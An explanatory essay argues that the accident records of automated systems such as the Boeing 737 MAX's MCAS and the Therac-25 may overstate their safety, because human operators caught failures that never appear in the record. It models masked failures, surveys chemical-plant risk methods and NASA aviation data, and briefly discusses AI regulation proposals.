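# Human operators as the hidden safeguard behind automation's safety record

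## The claim that a good safety record may have depended on people

In October 2018, an automatic system on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX kept pushing the plane's nose down during a flight from Bali to Jakarta. The crew switched the system off and landed safely. The next day, a different crew flying the same plane with the same fault did not switch it off, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

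Automatic systems built for a single job now fly airliners, regulate chemical plants, and drive trains and taxis. They have caused accidents, including the Lion Air crash, but so far no catastrophe, meaning harm that spreads far beyond the machine and the people near it. Some people take this as evidence that future systems of the same kind can safely run alone. But for most of that period, somebody sat in the cockpit or the control room. If those people caught a good share of the failures, the record reflects the safety of the machine and the person together. The question is whether, and by how much, it overstates how safe the machine would be without an operator.

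### Who can step in, and when

An operator is a person who runs or watches an automated system and can change what it does while it is working. The Lion Air pilots were operators, but Boeing's engineers were not, because they could only rewrite the software afterwards. Nor were the US regulators who grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019.

Containment means stopping a failure before it causes serious or spreading harm. Either a device or a person can do this. A modern lift has no attendant, but a mechanical brake grips the rails if the car drops too fast. A human backstop is an operator who contains an automation failure before it becomes an accident.

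A narrow system, such as a chess program or self-driving software, works in one domain. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives the example of an autonomous car that cannot make a legal chess move even when a chessboard is held in front of its cameras. Autonomy is a separate property, the extent to which a system acts without a person's approval or correction. A narrow autonomous system works in one domain and acts there without a person approving or correcting each action.

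Systems that fit this definition can differ greatly in the role people play. A radiologist who checks the software's marks on a scan before signing the report approves each result, so a bad one does no harm unless the radiologist lets it through. An airline pilot on autopilot is in a weaker position, because the machine acts first and the pilot has to notice a problem in time to fix it, a difficulty the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Nobody watches the lift, so any containment has to come from the machinery. People often call both the radiologist and the pilot "humans in the loop", which hides a large difference in what each can prevent. Much the same software may also run with a watchful driver one year and no driver the next, and people may be tempted to assume that the earlier safety record still applies.

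Catching a failure is also different from taking over after one, as the 737 MAX flights show. Boeing had added the system at fault, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. When a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved a surface at the tail to bring the nose down. On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor read about 20 degrees too high. Pilots could reverse each movement with a switch on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

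The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares the crews' responses. It reports that the crew from Bali reversed several of these movements before noticing the pattern. The captain then cut power to the tail motor, restored it, saw the problem return immediately, and cut the power again. The crew adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight.

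The crew on the next flight countered MCAS but did not cut power to the motor that moves the tail. The system pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots countered each push, though the last few only in part. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew met the same kind of failure on another 737 MAX. They did cut the power, but by then the tail was set for a dive and they had to pull hard on the controls to stay level. Shortly before impact the power was evidently back on, MCAS acted again, and 157 people died.

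Three crews faced the malfunction, and only one landed safely. Its success may have depended partly on chance. The Los Angeles Times (2019), citing two people familiar with the investigation, reported that an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit had diagnosed the fault and told the crew what to do. The Jakarta Post's *KNKT confirms presence of third pilot who saved earlier Lion Air flight* (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators had confirmed a third pilot was there. Three flights are too few to estimate how often pilots prevent a crash.

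Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS relied on pilots before the aircraft carried any passengers, whether or not the pilots knew it. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, the second-lowest of four grades, after assuming that the crew would recognise it and respond in time. That grade determined how demanding the safety requirements were. The NTSB found that Boeing tested pilots' reactions in the simulator without the other alarms that a bad sensor sets off. According to pilots' union leaders quoted by the Los Angeles Times, the aircraft's documentation contained no explanation of MCAS.

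### Aguirre's three-property test

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a way to separate AI systems that are too dangerous to build from those that only need care. He rates each system on its autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is the ability to carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, as autonomous vehicles and trading bots do. Generality is breadth, including tasks that the developers never trained the system to do. Intelligence is the ability to perform at the level of a human expert on whatever the system does best, as AlphaFold does when it predicts the shapes of proteins.

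Aguirre calls the combination of all three, at or above the level of top human experts, full artificial general intelligence, and wants governments to keep it from being built. The detailed proposal in the essay's appendix is a little less strict. It sets out tiers of requirements, several of which depend on a safety case, a documented argument that the risk stays below some stated level.

| System | Before training | Before deployment |
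|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees the bound, plus controls such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
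| Over the limits on computing power | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the limit | The same |

The outright ban in the table applies to models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations or run at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Below those limits, a developer could in principle build a system with all three properties, but would need prior approval and a guarantee that Aguirre thinks is very hard to provide.

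A self-driving car has autonomy but lacks generality. It counts as strong in intelligence if it drives as well as an expert. In that case it has two properties, and under Aguirre's scheme its maker would have to register it, make a safety case and submit to outside audits.

Aguirre's scheme is gentler on self-driving cars in one respect. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm those systems do, whether or not anyone was at fault. A narrow system, such as a self-driving car, could escape this stricter liability. Aguirre still thinks systems with two of the properties carry higher risk and "will require major efforts to manage". A tool in Aguirre's sense, like a chainsaw, lacks the inherent danger of a pet tiger, but it would still be unsafe to leave running unattended. Aguirre also calls for numerical guarantees on whatever a system does autonomously,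 and suggests that an expert virology system might belong in a higher tier even if it were narrow and took no actions.

### From a clean record to running alone

Narrow systems have run for decades without a catastrophe, which is real evidence of their safety. A system that can act in only one domain also has fewer ways to do harm than one that can act in many. These facts might suggest that narrow systems are harmless and can be left unsupervised, but they only partly support that conclusion.

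Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, holds that nobody can indefinitely control a machine smarter than people. In an interview with Triggernometry (2026), he pointed to protein folding, a major problem in medicine that a narrow AI system solved, and urged more work of that sort in place of general systems. He favors narrow systems partly because they are easier to test. Testers can try a narrow system on unusual cases, but "There are no edge cases with general intelligence," he says in the University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe*.

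But Yampolskiy also wants a human to decide whether to deploy each tool. A predicted protein shape has no effect until a scientist acts on it, usually after checking it in a laboratory. The good record of protein folding comes from the same arrangement as in radiology, with a person between the output and the world, so it is weak evidence about systems that act before a person reviews their output.

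*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an essay written for a prize competition on AI forecasts, comes closer to arguing from the accident record. It cites driverless vehicles as having a better safety record than the average human, but only in passing, to make the point that a capable system need not be enormous. It also concedes that narrow AI still carries "immense risks".

Neither writer goes as far as saying that a clean record justifies leaving narrow systems unattended. That full inference appears more often in decisions than in print. A railway or taxi company would be making it if it withdrew its drivers and cited its safety record from the years when they were there.

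Others deny that narrow systems are necessarily safe. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that expertise in one dangerous domain is enough for disaster, since a model with strong biological skills could help a malicious expert make a weapon, and large-scale cyberattacks do not need general intelligence either. The article expects the first society-wide harms to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. In its main examples, the danger comes from a user who wants to cause harm. That worry is serious, but the concern about operators is separate and would remain even if nobody ever misused a machine.

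### The objection in four premises

The objection to leaving narrow systems alone on the strength of their record runs as follows.

1. Automation has often failed in ways that could have caused accidents. A thorough search of flight, plant and hospital records that turned up few such failures would defeat this.
2. Operators did much of the containing. This falls if devices, or the failures' own tendency to fizzle out, account for nearly all of it.
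3. Companies are removing operators, or operators are losing the ability to intervene. Steady staffing, with operators who still perform well in surprise drills, would defeat this.
4. Nothing that replaces the operators contains failures as well as they did. Unattended systems that match their attended predecessors over enough use to compare serious accidents would refute this in their own domain.

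The conclusion is that the record overstates the safety of systems that run alone.

If the premises about past failures and past rescues hold, the old record makes the machine look safer than it would be without operators. Whether that is a concern depends on the other two premises. The record remains a fair guide where practised operators stay in place, because they helped produce it. Little is lost when operators leave if an automatic brake or a second sensor does their job equally well.

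The claim that replacing human operators removes a safeguard is too strong if it covers every machine. Lifts stayed safe after their attendants disappeared. A lift can stop between floors and wait, but an airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so the claim has to be assessed separately for each domain.

There is another reason to doubt that operators are disappearing. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI spreads slowly where safety is at stake. Its survey of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as criminal risk scoring, found that most used simple statistical methods that are decades old. If AI spread as slowly in transport and industry, there would be more time to find out what operators contribute before they were gone. Slow adoption does not protect their skills, however. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists human deskilling among the harms that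 may build up gradually, and a pilot can lose the ability to fly by hand while still in the job.

The argument also assumes that operators prevent more accidents than they cause, by a margin larger than any replacement could make up. Otherwise, the record would not overstate how safe the machine is on its own. Operators get tired, misread instruments and switch off equipment that is working, so a machine that runs alone avoids their mistakes but loses their help in preventing accidents. A count of accidents cannot settle whether the assumption holds, because it includes the accidents operators caused but not the ones they prevented.

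## How operators who catch failures change an accident record

Three quantities are enough to account for the accidents that operators prevent. Let f be the rate at which a machine fails in ways that would end in an accident if no operator stepped in. This excludes failures caught by devices on the machine itself, such as the brake on a lift. Let m be the operator's miss probability, where a miss probability is the chance that a safeguard, human or mechanical, fails to catch a dangerous failure. Let h be the rate of accidents that operators cause while the machine is working properly.

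The accident record, meaning accidents per unit of use, is then

A = f × m + h

The number of failures that the operator missed is f × m. The remaining f × (1 − m) are masked failures, which would have caused accidents but are missing from the record because the operator caught them.

If a company removes the operator, m and h both drop out. Suppose a replacement safeguard takes over with a miss probability of b, where b = 1 means that there is no replacement at all. The accident rate becomes f × b. The old record overstates the safety of the unattended machine when f × b is greater than f × m + h. Dividing both sides by f gives the break-even condition:

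b > m + h/f

A replacement can therefore miss somewhat more failures than the operator did without raising the total number of accidents, because it removes the accidents the operator caused. The allowance is h/f, the number of accidents that operators cause for each dangerous failure of the machine. It would be smaller if the replacement caused accidents of its own, for example by braking hard for no reason.

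In this notation, the four premises of the objection are that f is large, that m has been small, that m is rising or the operator is leaving, and that b will be too high.

### Two systems with the same record

Imagine two automated systems, each with one accident per million operations.

| Per million operations | Operator catches nearly everything | Operator catches nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures (f) | 10 | 0.5 |
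| Operator's miss probability (m) | 0.05 | 1 |
| Accidents operators cause (h) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accident record (A) | 1 | 1 |
| Failures operators catch | 9.5 | 0 |
| Accidents with no operator and no replacement | 10 | 0.5 |
| Break-even value of b | 0.1 | 2 |

If a machine fails dangerously ten times and a good operator misses one failure in twenty, the missed failures cause half an accident on average. The operator's own mistakes add another half, for a total of one. Without the operator, all ten failures become accidents, so the earlier record made the machine look ten times safer than it is. A replacement for the operator would have to catch more than nine failures in ten to improve on that record.

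With the useless operator, machine failures account for half of the accidents and the operator causes the other half, so removing the operator would halve the accident rate. The break-even value of b is 2, but b is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so any replacement would be an improvement.

The same record therefore supports opposite decisions. Reading the accident reports more closely would not help choose between them, because in both systems half the accidents begin with the machine and half with the operator. The systems differ only in the operations that ended without an accident. Operators of one system made 9.5 rescues per million operations, and operators of the other made none.

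*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), a study for NASA, reports that analysts implicate human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents, and that people have used this figure to justify plans for aircraft with little or no human role. Its example is Uber, which cited pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators of city air taxis would want to reach full autonomy quickly.

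Suppose pilots caused all of the accidents in the 80%. With one accident per million operations, h is 0.8 and f × m is 0.2. If pilots miss one dangerous failure in twenty, f is 4, and removing them quadruples the accidents. If they miss half, f is 0.4, and removing them cuts accidents by 60%. The 80% figure fits either case. An accident that the machine began and the crew failed to stop may also be recorded as human error, so the 80% may include accidents that pilots did not cause.

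Holbrook and colleagues conclude that any safety estimate for autonomous aircraft is "incomplete and inherently suspect" until researchers understand how people contribute to safety. They compare the problem to one the statistician Abraham Wald worked on during the Second World War. Planners had mapped the bullet holes on returning bombers and wanted to put armour where the holes clustered. Wald saw that the armour belonged where there were no holes, because planes hit in those places had not come back. Aviation has the opposite gap in its data, because analysts study the few flights that went wrong and seldom the many on which a crew dealt with a problem. Their NASA study is mostly about how to collect the missing data, and it does not estimate f or m. It cites a finding that crews have to deal with a malfunction on 20% of flights, but not every such malfunction would otherwise have caused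 a crash.

If we knew h and m, we could calculate the failure rate from the record as f = (A − h)/m. With A at 1 and h at 0.5, f is 1 if operators miss half the failures, 5 if they miss a tenth, and 50 if they miss a hundredth. For a given record, better operators mean that the machine must be more dangerous, so a very good record achieved with very good operators is the weakest evidence of how the machine would perform alone.

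A company could instead remove the operator and watch the new record, but this is slow. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that when fatal accidents occur once in ten million operations, accident statistics can take up to six years to show the effect of a single safety measure. The problem is worse for small fleets. In the system with the good operator, removing the operator makes accidents ten times as frequent. A company that ran 100,000 operations unattended would expect one accident, but would have about a 37% chance of having none, compared with about 90% at the old rate. An accident-free start is therefore only modest evidence that the unattended system is as safe as the old one.

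The calculation assumes that f stays the same when the operator leaves, and it may not. Operators also keep trouble from starting, for example when a pilot slows down early because the aircraft ahead is slow. Losing that foresight would raise f. Better machines, however, would lower it. If improved software cut dangerous failures from ten per million operations to one, the system with the good operator could run without anyone and keep its old accident rate. This is probably the best reply to the objection, and a company could be right to make it, but it would need evidence other than a low accident count that failures had become rarer.

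### An operator who stays but catches less

Accidents can become more frequent with the same machine and staffing if the operator starts missing more failures. If the operator in the first system goes from missing 5% of failures to missing 30%, the accident rate rises from 1 to 3.5 per million operations (10 × 0.3 + 0.5). The second system cannot get worse in this way, since its operator never caught anything.

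Such a decline will not show up in the accident record for a while. A ten-year average includes years when the operator was still sharp, so it overstates how well the operator catches failures now.

Erosion of the operator's skill also makes removing the operator look better than it is. At m = 0.3, the break-even value of b rises from 0.1 to 0.35. Suppose the company now replaces the operator with a device that misses 20% of failures. Accidents fall from 3.5 to 2 per million operations, and the company can truthfully report that automation made the system safer, even though the rate is still twice what it was when the operator was in practice. Whether removal helped depends on which period it is compared with, and the operator may already have lost much of the skill by the most recent one.

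### How chemical engineers put a number on the operator

Chemical plants had to deal with this problem early, because the worst accidents there are too rare to count. Engineers there use a method called layers of protection analysis, in which they estimate how often something will go wrong and multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails. The method emerged in the late 1980s and 1990s, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, set it out in its 2001 book *Layer of Protection Analysis*. According to the book, companies had sometimes decided how many safeguards a plant needed by "the loudness or persistence of an individual". The layers it lists include relief valves, blast walls, automatic shutdown systems and human intervention.

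*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) gives the formula. The Process Safety Leadership Group drew up this British guidance after petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield depot in 2005 and exploded. The analyst multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by each protective layer's probability of failing when needed, then compares the product with a tolerable frequency. If the operator is the only layer, the product is f × m.

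The guidance gives the example of a weekly task with a 1% chance of a particular mistake each time, which produces 52 × 0.01, or 0.52, mistakes a year. If each mistake would overfill a tank unless something stopped it, a second worker who answers a separate high-level alarm, and misses it one time in ten, would cut overflows to 0.052 a year, or about one every 19 years. Adding an automatic shut-off valve that also fails one time in ten would reduce that to about one every 190 years. If the company then removed the second worker, the expected interval would drop back to 19 years, and the analyst could see this before any tank overflowed.

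The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives 0.1, or one in ten, as the typical probability that an operator fails to take the correct action in a well-designed system. The lowest figure it allows is 0.01, and only where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps checking them. For plants with major hazards, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an alarm and the person who answers it as a single safeguard that can cut risk by up to a factor of ten. A company that claims a larger reduction has to meet the stricter standard for automatic safety systems.

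The figure comes with conditions. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, describe current practice; IPL stands for independent protection layer. The authors are consultants, and two of them helped write the 2001 book. They accept 0.1 without further calculation if all of the following hold:

- the operator has at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act
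- there are explicit criteria and instructions for the response
- the response does not depend on several people
- the operator can see whether the action is working

If any of these fails, the company has to calculate the figure or support it with data from its own site. The company must also train everyone who might be on shift, including stand-ins, and show through drills or another accepted check that they can respond in time.

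An operator also has to be independent of whatever went wrong. Bridges and colleagues give no credit for a rescue by the person who made the original mistake, since the tiredness or bad instructions that led to it may still be there. The Buncefield guidance applies the same rule to equipment. An alarm driven by a stuck tank gauge cannot count as a safeguard, and neither can an operator who can stop the flow only with a valve that has already jammed. A common-cause failure, one fault that defeats several safeguards at once, would make the multiplication meaningless.

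By these criteria, the second Lion Air crew's response to MCAS would not have qualified for the default 0.1, because the crew had two pilots, only about six minutes, and no written instructions for the system. The Buncefield guidance warns that the chance of failure may rise further in an emergency.

The 0.1 is a planning convention, rounded to the nearest power of ten and meant to be cautious, so it gives a sense of scale but does not show that operators actually catch nine failures in ten. If operators performed at 0.1 and caused no accidents themselves, an accident record would make the machine look ten times safer than it is. At 0.01, which HSE treats as the limit, the factor would be 100. If operators caused half the accidents on record, as in the two imaginary systems, the factors would be 5 and 50. Where the conditions do not hold, m could be close to 1, and the record might overstate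 the machine's safety only slightly or not at all.

The method also makes companies account for the protection they lose when they remove a safeguard, which an argument from a clean record does not. An engineer who removes a layer has to take its factor out of the multiplication and, if the result exceeds the tolerable frequency, reduce the risk another way. CCPS includes a section on evaluating the effect of taking a safety system out of service. A railway or taxi company that removes its drivers could do the same calculation, but it would need to estimate m, which is harder for a driver than for a plant worker answering one known alarm.

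### The Therac-25, which lost its interlocks

The closest historical test of the argument involves radiation machines for treating cancer. In the 1970s, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and a French company, CGR, built the Therac-20, which could deliver either electrons or X-rays. They based it on an older machine that worked without a computer and kept that machine's hardware interlocks, devices that physically prevent an unsafe action. The computer only added convenience. AECL then designed the Therac-25 on its own, reusing some of the earlier software and relying much more on the computer for safety. According to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), the company decided not to duplicate all the existing hardware safety mechanisms.

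Hospitals in the US and Canada installed eleven Therac-25s. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result.

Two of the deaths followed treatment at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986, the operator there typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then moved the cursor up and corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, but because of a flaw in the program, it checked for corrections only during the first part of that time. Her correction appeared on the screen and reached the part of the program that positioned the equipment, but not the part that set the beam, so the machine was positioned for electrons with its beam set for X-rays. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads, and later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second.

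After the accident, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, checked whether the Therac-20 had the same fault. His centre used its Therac-20 for teaching, and whenever a new class started, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. Borger found that new students edited the settings in unusual ways, some of which set off the same software bug. On the Therac-20, separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so Leveson and Turner describe the bug there as "just a nuisance".

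For this fault, then, f on the Therac-20 was well above zero although the accident record was clean, and the same fault killed people when it occurred in a machine without the circuits. The failures had been blowing fuses at the Chicago centre since the day it acquired its Therac-20, but nobody connected them with a danger to patients until the deaths in Texas.

AECL's engineers had come close to treating a clean record as evidence of safety. Their 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out software errors because they assumed that extensive testing, including use in the field, had reduced them. A medical physicist wrote after the accidents that the excellent record of earlier machines had reassured the industry, and that "perhaps, though, we have been spoiled by this success". Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs, so a program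 that has worked for years in one machine may be dangerous in another.

The Therac-25 also had a good record of its own at first. The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident. The fault appeared only when someone edited the settings quickly, and the operator had become faster with practice. Her speed made the fault more likely to appear, so in this case f depended on the operator.

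The comparison between the two machines is not a controlled experiment. The Therac-25 was a new design, and Leveson and Turner also blame poor software engineering, unrealistic risk assessments and AECL's failure to follow up reports of injuries. Only the two Tyler overdoses have been traced to the bug the machines are known to have shared. The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, came from another bug, in which a counter returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program then skipped a check on the position of the equipment. Nobody has established which software errors, if any, caused the other three.

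The safeguard that AECL dropped was a device. The case shows that a safeguard can hide a lethal fault for years and that removing the safeguard can expose the fault, but not that people are good at hiding faults in this way. A circuit that blocks the beam works equally well at any hour, and it does not need to understand what has gone wrong.

The Therac-25 had an operator at its controls, but she could not prevent the overdoses. At Tyler, the console displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and showed a dose far below the prescribed one. The machine often paused for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second dose. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. When the same thing happened to another patient three weeks later, the intercom was working and she ran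 into the room at once, but he had already received the overdose, and he died within three weeks. For this fault m was effectively 1, since the dose took less than a second to deliver. Having an operator at the console made the machine look supervised without making it safer. Leveson and Turner argue that designers cannot leave operators to verify software without giving them some means of detecting its errors.

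In 1987, US and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine until it was repaired. The repairs included a hardware circuit that shut the beam off after a single abnormal pulse, whatever the software was doing, and an interlock that blocked the beam if the equipment was in the wrong position.

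## How often operators have caught failures

The best evidence on how often operators catch failures comes from airlines, because many of them let trained observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights. In these Line Operations Safety Audits, the observer records each threat and crew error, and how the crew dealt with it. A "threat" is anything that complicates the flight and could reduce its safety margin.

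PARC/CAST (2013), a working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers that advised the US Federal Aviation Administration, had audit results from 9,155 flights worldwide. Observers noted an aircraft malfunction as a threat on about 20% of them, or some 1,800 flights. The group found that crews routinely manage these malfunctions, usually with a checklist written for them, and that "the aviation system is designed to rely on that mitigation".

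The group gives everyday examples of this reliance, in which the operator is a safeguard by design. Some of the holding patterns stored in flight computers are wrong, and regulators expect pilots to check them. Regulators also sometimes accept less precise equipment because they assume pilots will make up the difference, for instance by checking the aircraft's position on a map display as the takeoff roll begins.

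Airlines and manufacturers also told the group that failures with no checklist may be becoming more common. Cockpit systems now depend on one another so heavily that manufacturers struggle to test every combination of faults.

### What the 20% counts

The share of flights with malfunctions depends heavily on what observers count. PARC/CAST counted a malfunction whenever equipment failed to work or worked improperly, which includes many faults that would never bring down an aircraft. Audit results published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, use a broader category of aircraft threats, which groups malfunctions with anomalies and "MELs", items that an airliner may legally fly without. Observers found these threats on 32% of flights across the whole audit archive, and on 52% in one set of flights.

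Later writers described the 20% figure in stronger terms than the audits had. Holbrook and colleagues wrote of malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention". Samu and Kiernan (2025), in *Advancing Aviation Safety Through In-Time Safety Management, Resilience, and Learning*, wrote that pilots "must intervene" on about 20% of flights. But watching a crew work through a checklist does not show what would have happened if the crew had done nothing.

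PARC/CAST also reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents involving the systems that control an airliner's flight path. Investigators named a malfunction as a factor in 15% of the accidents, while 20% of normal flights had a malfunction. If malfunctions were very dangerous and crews were only moderately good at handling them, malfunctions should be much more common in accidents than in normal flights. Either most malfunctions are mild or crews handle them very well, but these figures don't show which. The two percentages are also not strictly comparable, because observers noted any malfunction that posed a threat, while accident investigators named only those that contributed to the accident.

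Malfunctions appeared in more than half of the major incidents, which PARC/CAST describes as cases where pilots successfully dealt with the risk. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an incident is by definition an event that did not become an accident.

The same audits suggest that not every hazard needs a rescue. Airlines generally tell pilots to abandon a landing if the aircraft is not at the right speed and on the right path by a set height. Of the approaches that did not meet these conditions, 87% ended in a normal landing and another 10% in a safe landing that exceeded some limit, such as by touching down slightly long. Crews abandoned only 3%, and nearly all of those climbs back into the air also exceeded a limit. Pilots were still flying the aircraft and no doubt correcting it on the way down, so these figures do not show how often an unattended aircraft would have landed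 safely.

### A ratio of 157,000 to one

In *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), NASA psychologist Holbrook combined the 20% with accident statistics in what he called a thought experiment. He wanted to show how little of what pilots do is recorded in safety databases.

He began with Boeing's count of 244 million jet departures and 388 accidents worldwide from 2007 to 2016. Applying the 80% figure for human error, he attributed 310 of the accidents to people, leaving 78. The other 243,999,612 flights had no accident. If pilots intervened to manage a malfunction on 20% of those, they did so on about 48.8 million flights.

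Dividing 48.8 million by 310 gives about 157,000, the ratio that made the calculation famous. In *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), published in the magazine of ALPA, the largest US pilots' union, a NASA team wrote that pilots had intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for each human error that contributed to an accident. The team, too, called it a thought exercise. BALPA, the British pilots' union, repeated the ratio as one that a NASA study had "estimated".

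The ratio compares 310 accidents with 48.8 million flights on which something broke and the crew dealt with it. Those flights can't all be counted as averted accidents, because often a backup system would have taken over, or the aircraft would have flown on with a dead display or a faulty sensor and landed normally.

The ratio is still useful as a break-even point. If exactly one intervention in 157,000 averted an accident, pilots prevented 310 accidents in those ten years, as many as human error contributed to. If the share was higher, they prevented more than that. The table shows how the result changes with the share. It assumes that removing the pilots would eliminate all 310 accidents blamed on human error and that nothing else would deal with the malfunctions.

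| Share of interventions that averted an accident | Accidents averted | Accidents without pilots | Compared with the actual 388 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 4,958 | 13 times as many |
| 1 in 100,000 | 488 | 566 | 1.5 times as many |
| 1 in 157,000 | 310 | 388 | The same |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 49 | 127 | A third as many |

The first assumption favours automation, because some of the 310 probably began with a fault and would still happen without pilots. But the second favours the pilots, because any airliner flown without them would have something to replace them.

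The audits allow a very rough guess at the true share. Across the ICAO archive, observers linked 15% of aircraft threats to a crew error. Such threats occurred on 32% of flights, so crews mishandled one on about 5% of flights. That would be nearly 12 million flights over Holbrook's ten years. If malfunctions contributed to 15% of the 388 accidents, as they did in PARC/CAST's sample, they contributed to 58 accidents, or about one for every 200,000 mishandled malfunctions.

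The three percentages come from different samples, so the result could easily be several times too high or too low. It suggests that ordinary malfunctions are mild enough that even clumsy handling is nearly always harmless. But a crew that handles a malfunction badly can still notice and correct the problem. An empty cockpit with no replacement for the crew would have an accident rate above one in 200,000, and a rate only slightly above that would pass the break-even point. On this evidence pilots probably prevent more accidents than they cause, but the margin could be small or very large.

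Crews also deal with problems other than malfunctions. PARC/CAST found that only one flight in ten goes as the crew originally planned it and entered it in the flight computer, and that bad weather is a threat on almost 60% of flights. Holbrook's figure of 48.8 million leaves out any rescue from a storm or a controller's mistake, and it includes many malfunctions that needed no rescue.

Other versions of the calculation are less useful. Barshi (2025), also at NASA, argues in *Why Didn't They Just Follow the Procedure?* that 157,000 is conservative, because pilots intervene in some way on every flight and human limitations lie behind every accident. Barshi divides all the safe flights by all the accidents and gets 628,865 to one. This ratio only restates the accident rate. It would be the same if pilots had caught no failures on the safe flights, so it gives no information about masked failures.

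A white paper opposing smaller crews, published on the pilots' site Cleared to Dream, says that when pilots step in, 99.9994% of malfunctions end without an accident. That figure appears to come from dividing the 310 accidents by the 48.8 million flights and subtracting the result from 100%, which treats every accident involving human error as a malfunction that a pilot failed to manage. In any case, more than 99.9998% of all flights end without an accident, so a slightly lower figure for flights with malfunctions cannot show that the crews prevented accidents.

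### Why the successes are missing

Barshi's version of the table labels the 310 accidents "Frequently Studied" and the 48.8 million interventions "Rarely Recognized". NASA's researchers have a good explanation for this difference in attention. In interviews with Holbrook and colleagues, pilots and air traffic controllers described adapting to routine trouble as part of the job, so they saw no reason to report it. In a survey reported in Holbrook's slides, 92% of tower controllers said they adapted this way at least once a day.

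Reporting systems have few ways to record operators catching failures. NASA's database of incident reports takes in almost 2,000 a week and has detailed codes for what went wrong, but only a few for how people fixed it. Cockpit observers describe good work by crews, but mostly in free text, which is hard to count. Holbrook and Null (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, compare the problem to preventive medicine, where success means that something doesn't happen.

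An experiment by Holbrook and colleagues shows how researchers might recover some of the missing data. They took recordings from 1,000 flights, half of which had been going too fast at 1,000 feet while approaching to land. An algorithm learned which patterns came before the excess speed. The researchers then looked at flights that showed the same patterns but never went too fast, and found that pilots had acted in time, for example by resetting the target speed or slowing the descent. Applied to more serious events, the method could give a count of masked failures. Excess speed at 1,000 feet is far less serious than a crash, so the experiment does not supply the share needed for the break-even calculation.

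### Rescues that investigators wrote up

Accident reports give a lower limit on the number of rescues. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, analysed 14 accidents in which the crew prevented a worse outcome. They range from an Aloha Airlines flight that lost part of its roof in 1988 to a Southwest flight whose engine broke apart in 2018. Fourteen rescues in thirty years is far fewer than 310 accidents in ten years, but the researchers chose cases to learn from and did not try to count every rescue.

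On most of the 14 flights, the trouble began with a failed engine, bad fuel or torn metal. These flights show how valuable pilots are, but they provide little evidence of how often automation itself goes wrong. Flights on which software behaved incorrectly, or on which the crew turned a manageable fault into a disaster, are more relevant to that question.

In August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 flying from Perth suddenly pitched up and climbed about 3,000 feet, losing speed until the stall warning sounded. Australian investigators found that a software error had let the flight computers use data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The aircraft's manuals had no specific instructions for this situation. The pilots disconnected the autopilot, flew by hand and returned to Perth. PARC/CAST cites the flight as an example of pilots having to rely on their own knowledge and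 skill.

Qantas flight 72, one of the 14, is harder to judge. In October 2008, one of the Airbus A330's three air-data units sent false readings that got past a filter meant to reject them, and the flight computers twice pushed the nose down. More than 100 people were injured, many by hitting the ceiling. The false commands were brief, and the aircraft then responded to the controls of the pilots, who landed at a remote airfield in Western Australia. Nobody knows whether the automation could have landed the aircraft with the faulty unit still feeding it data.

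Sometimes the pilot and the automation both contribute to a safe outcome. When a US Airways Airbus lost both engines after hitting a flock of birds in January 2009, the captain chose to land on the Hudson River, which investigators judged the option most likely to be survivable. They also found that the aircraft's automatic stall protection had helped.

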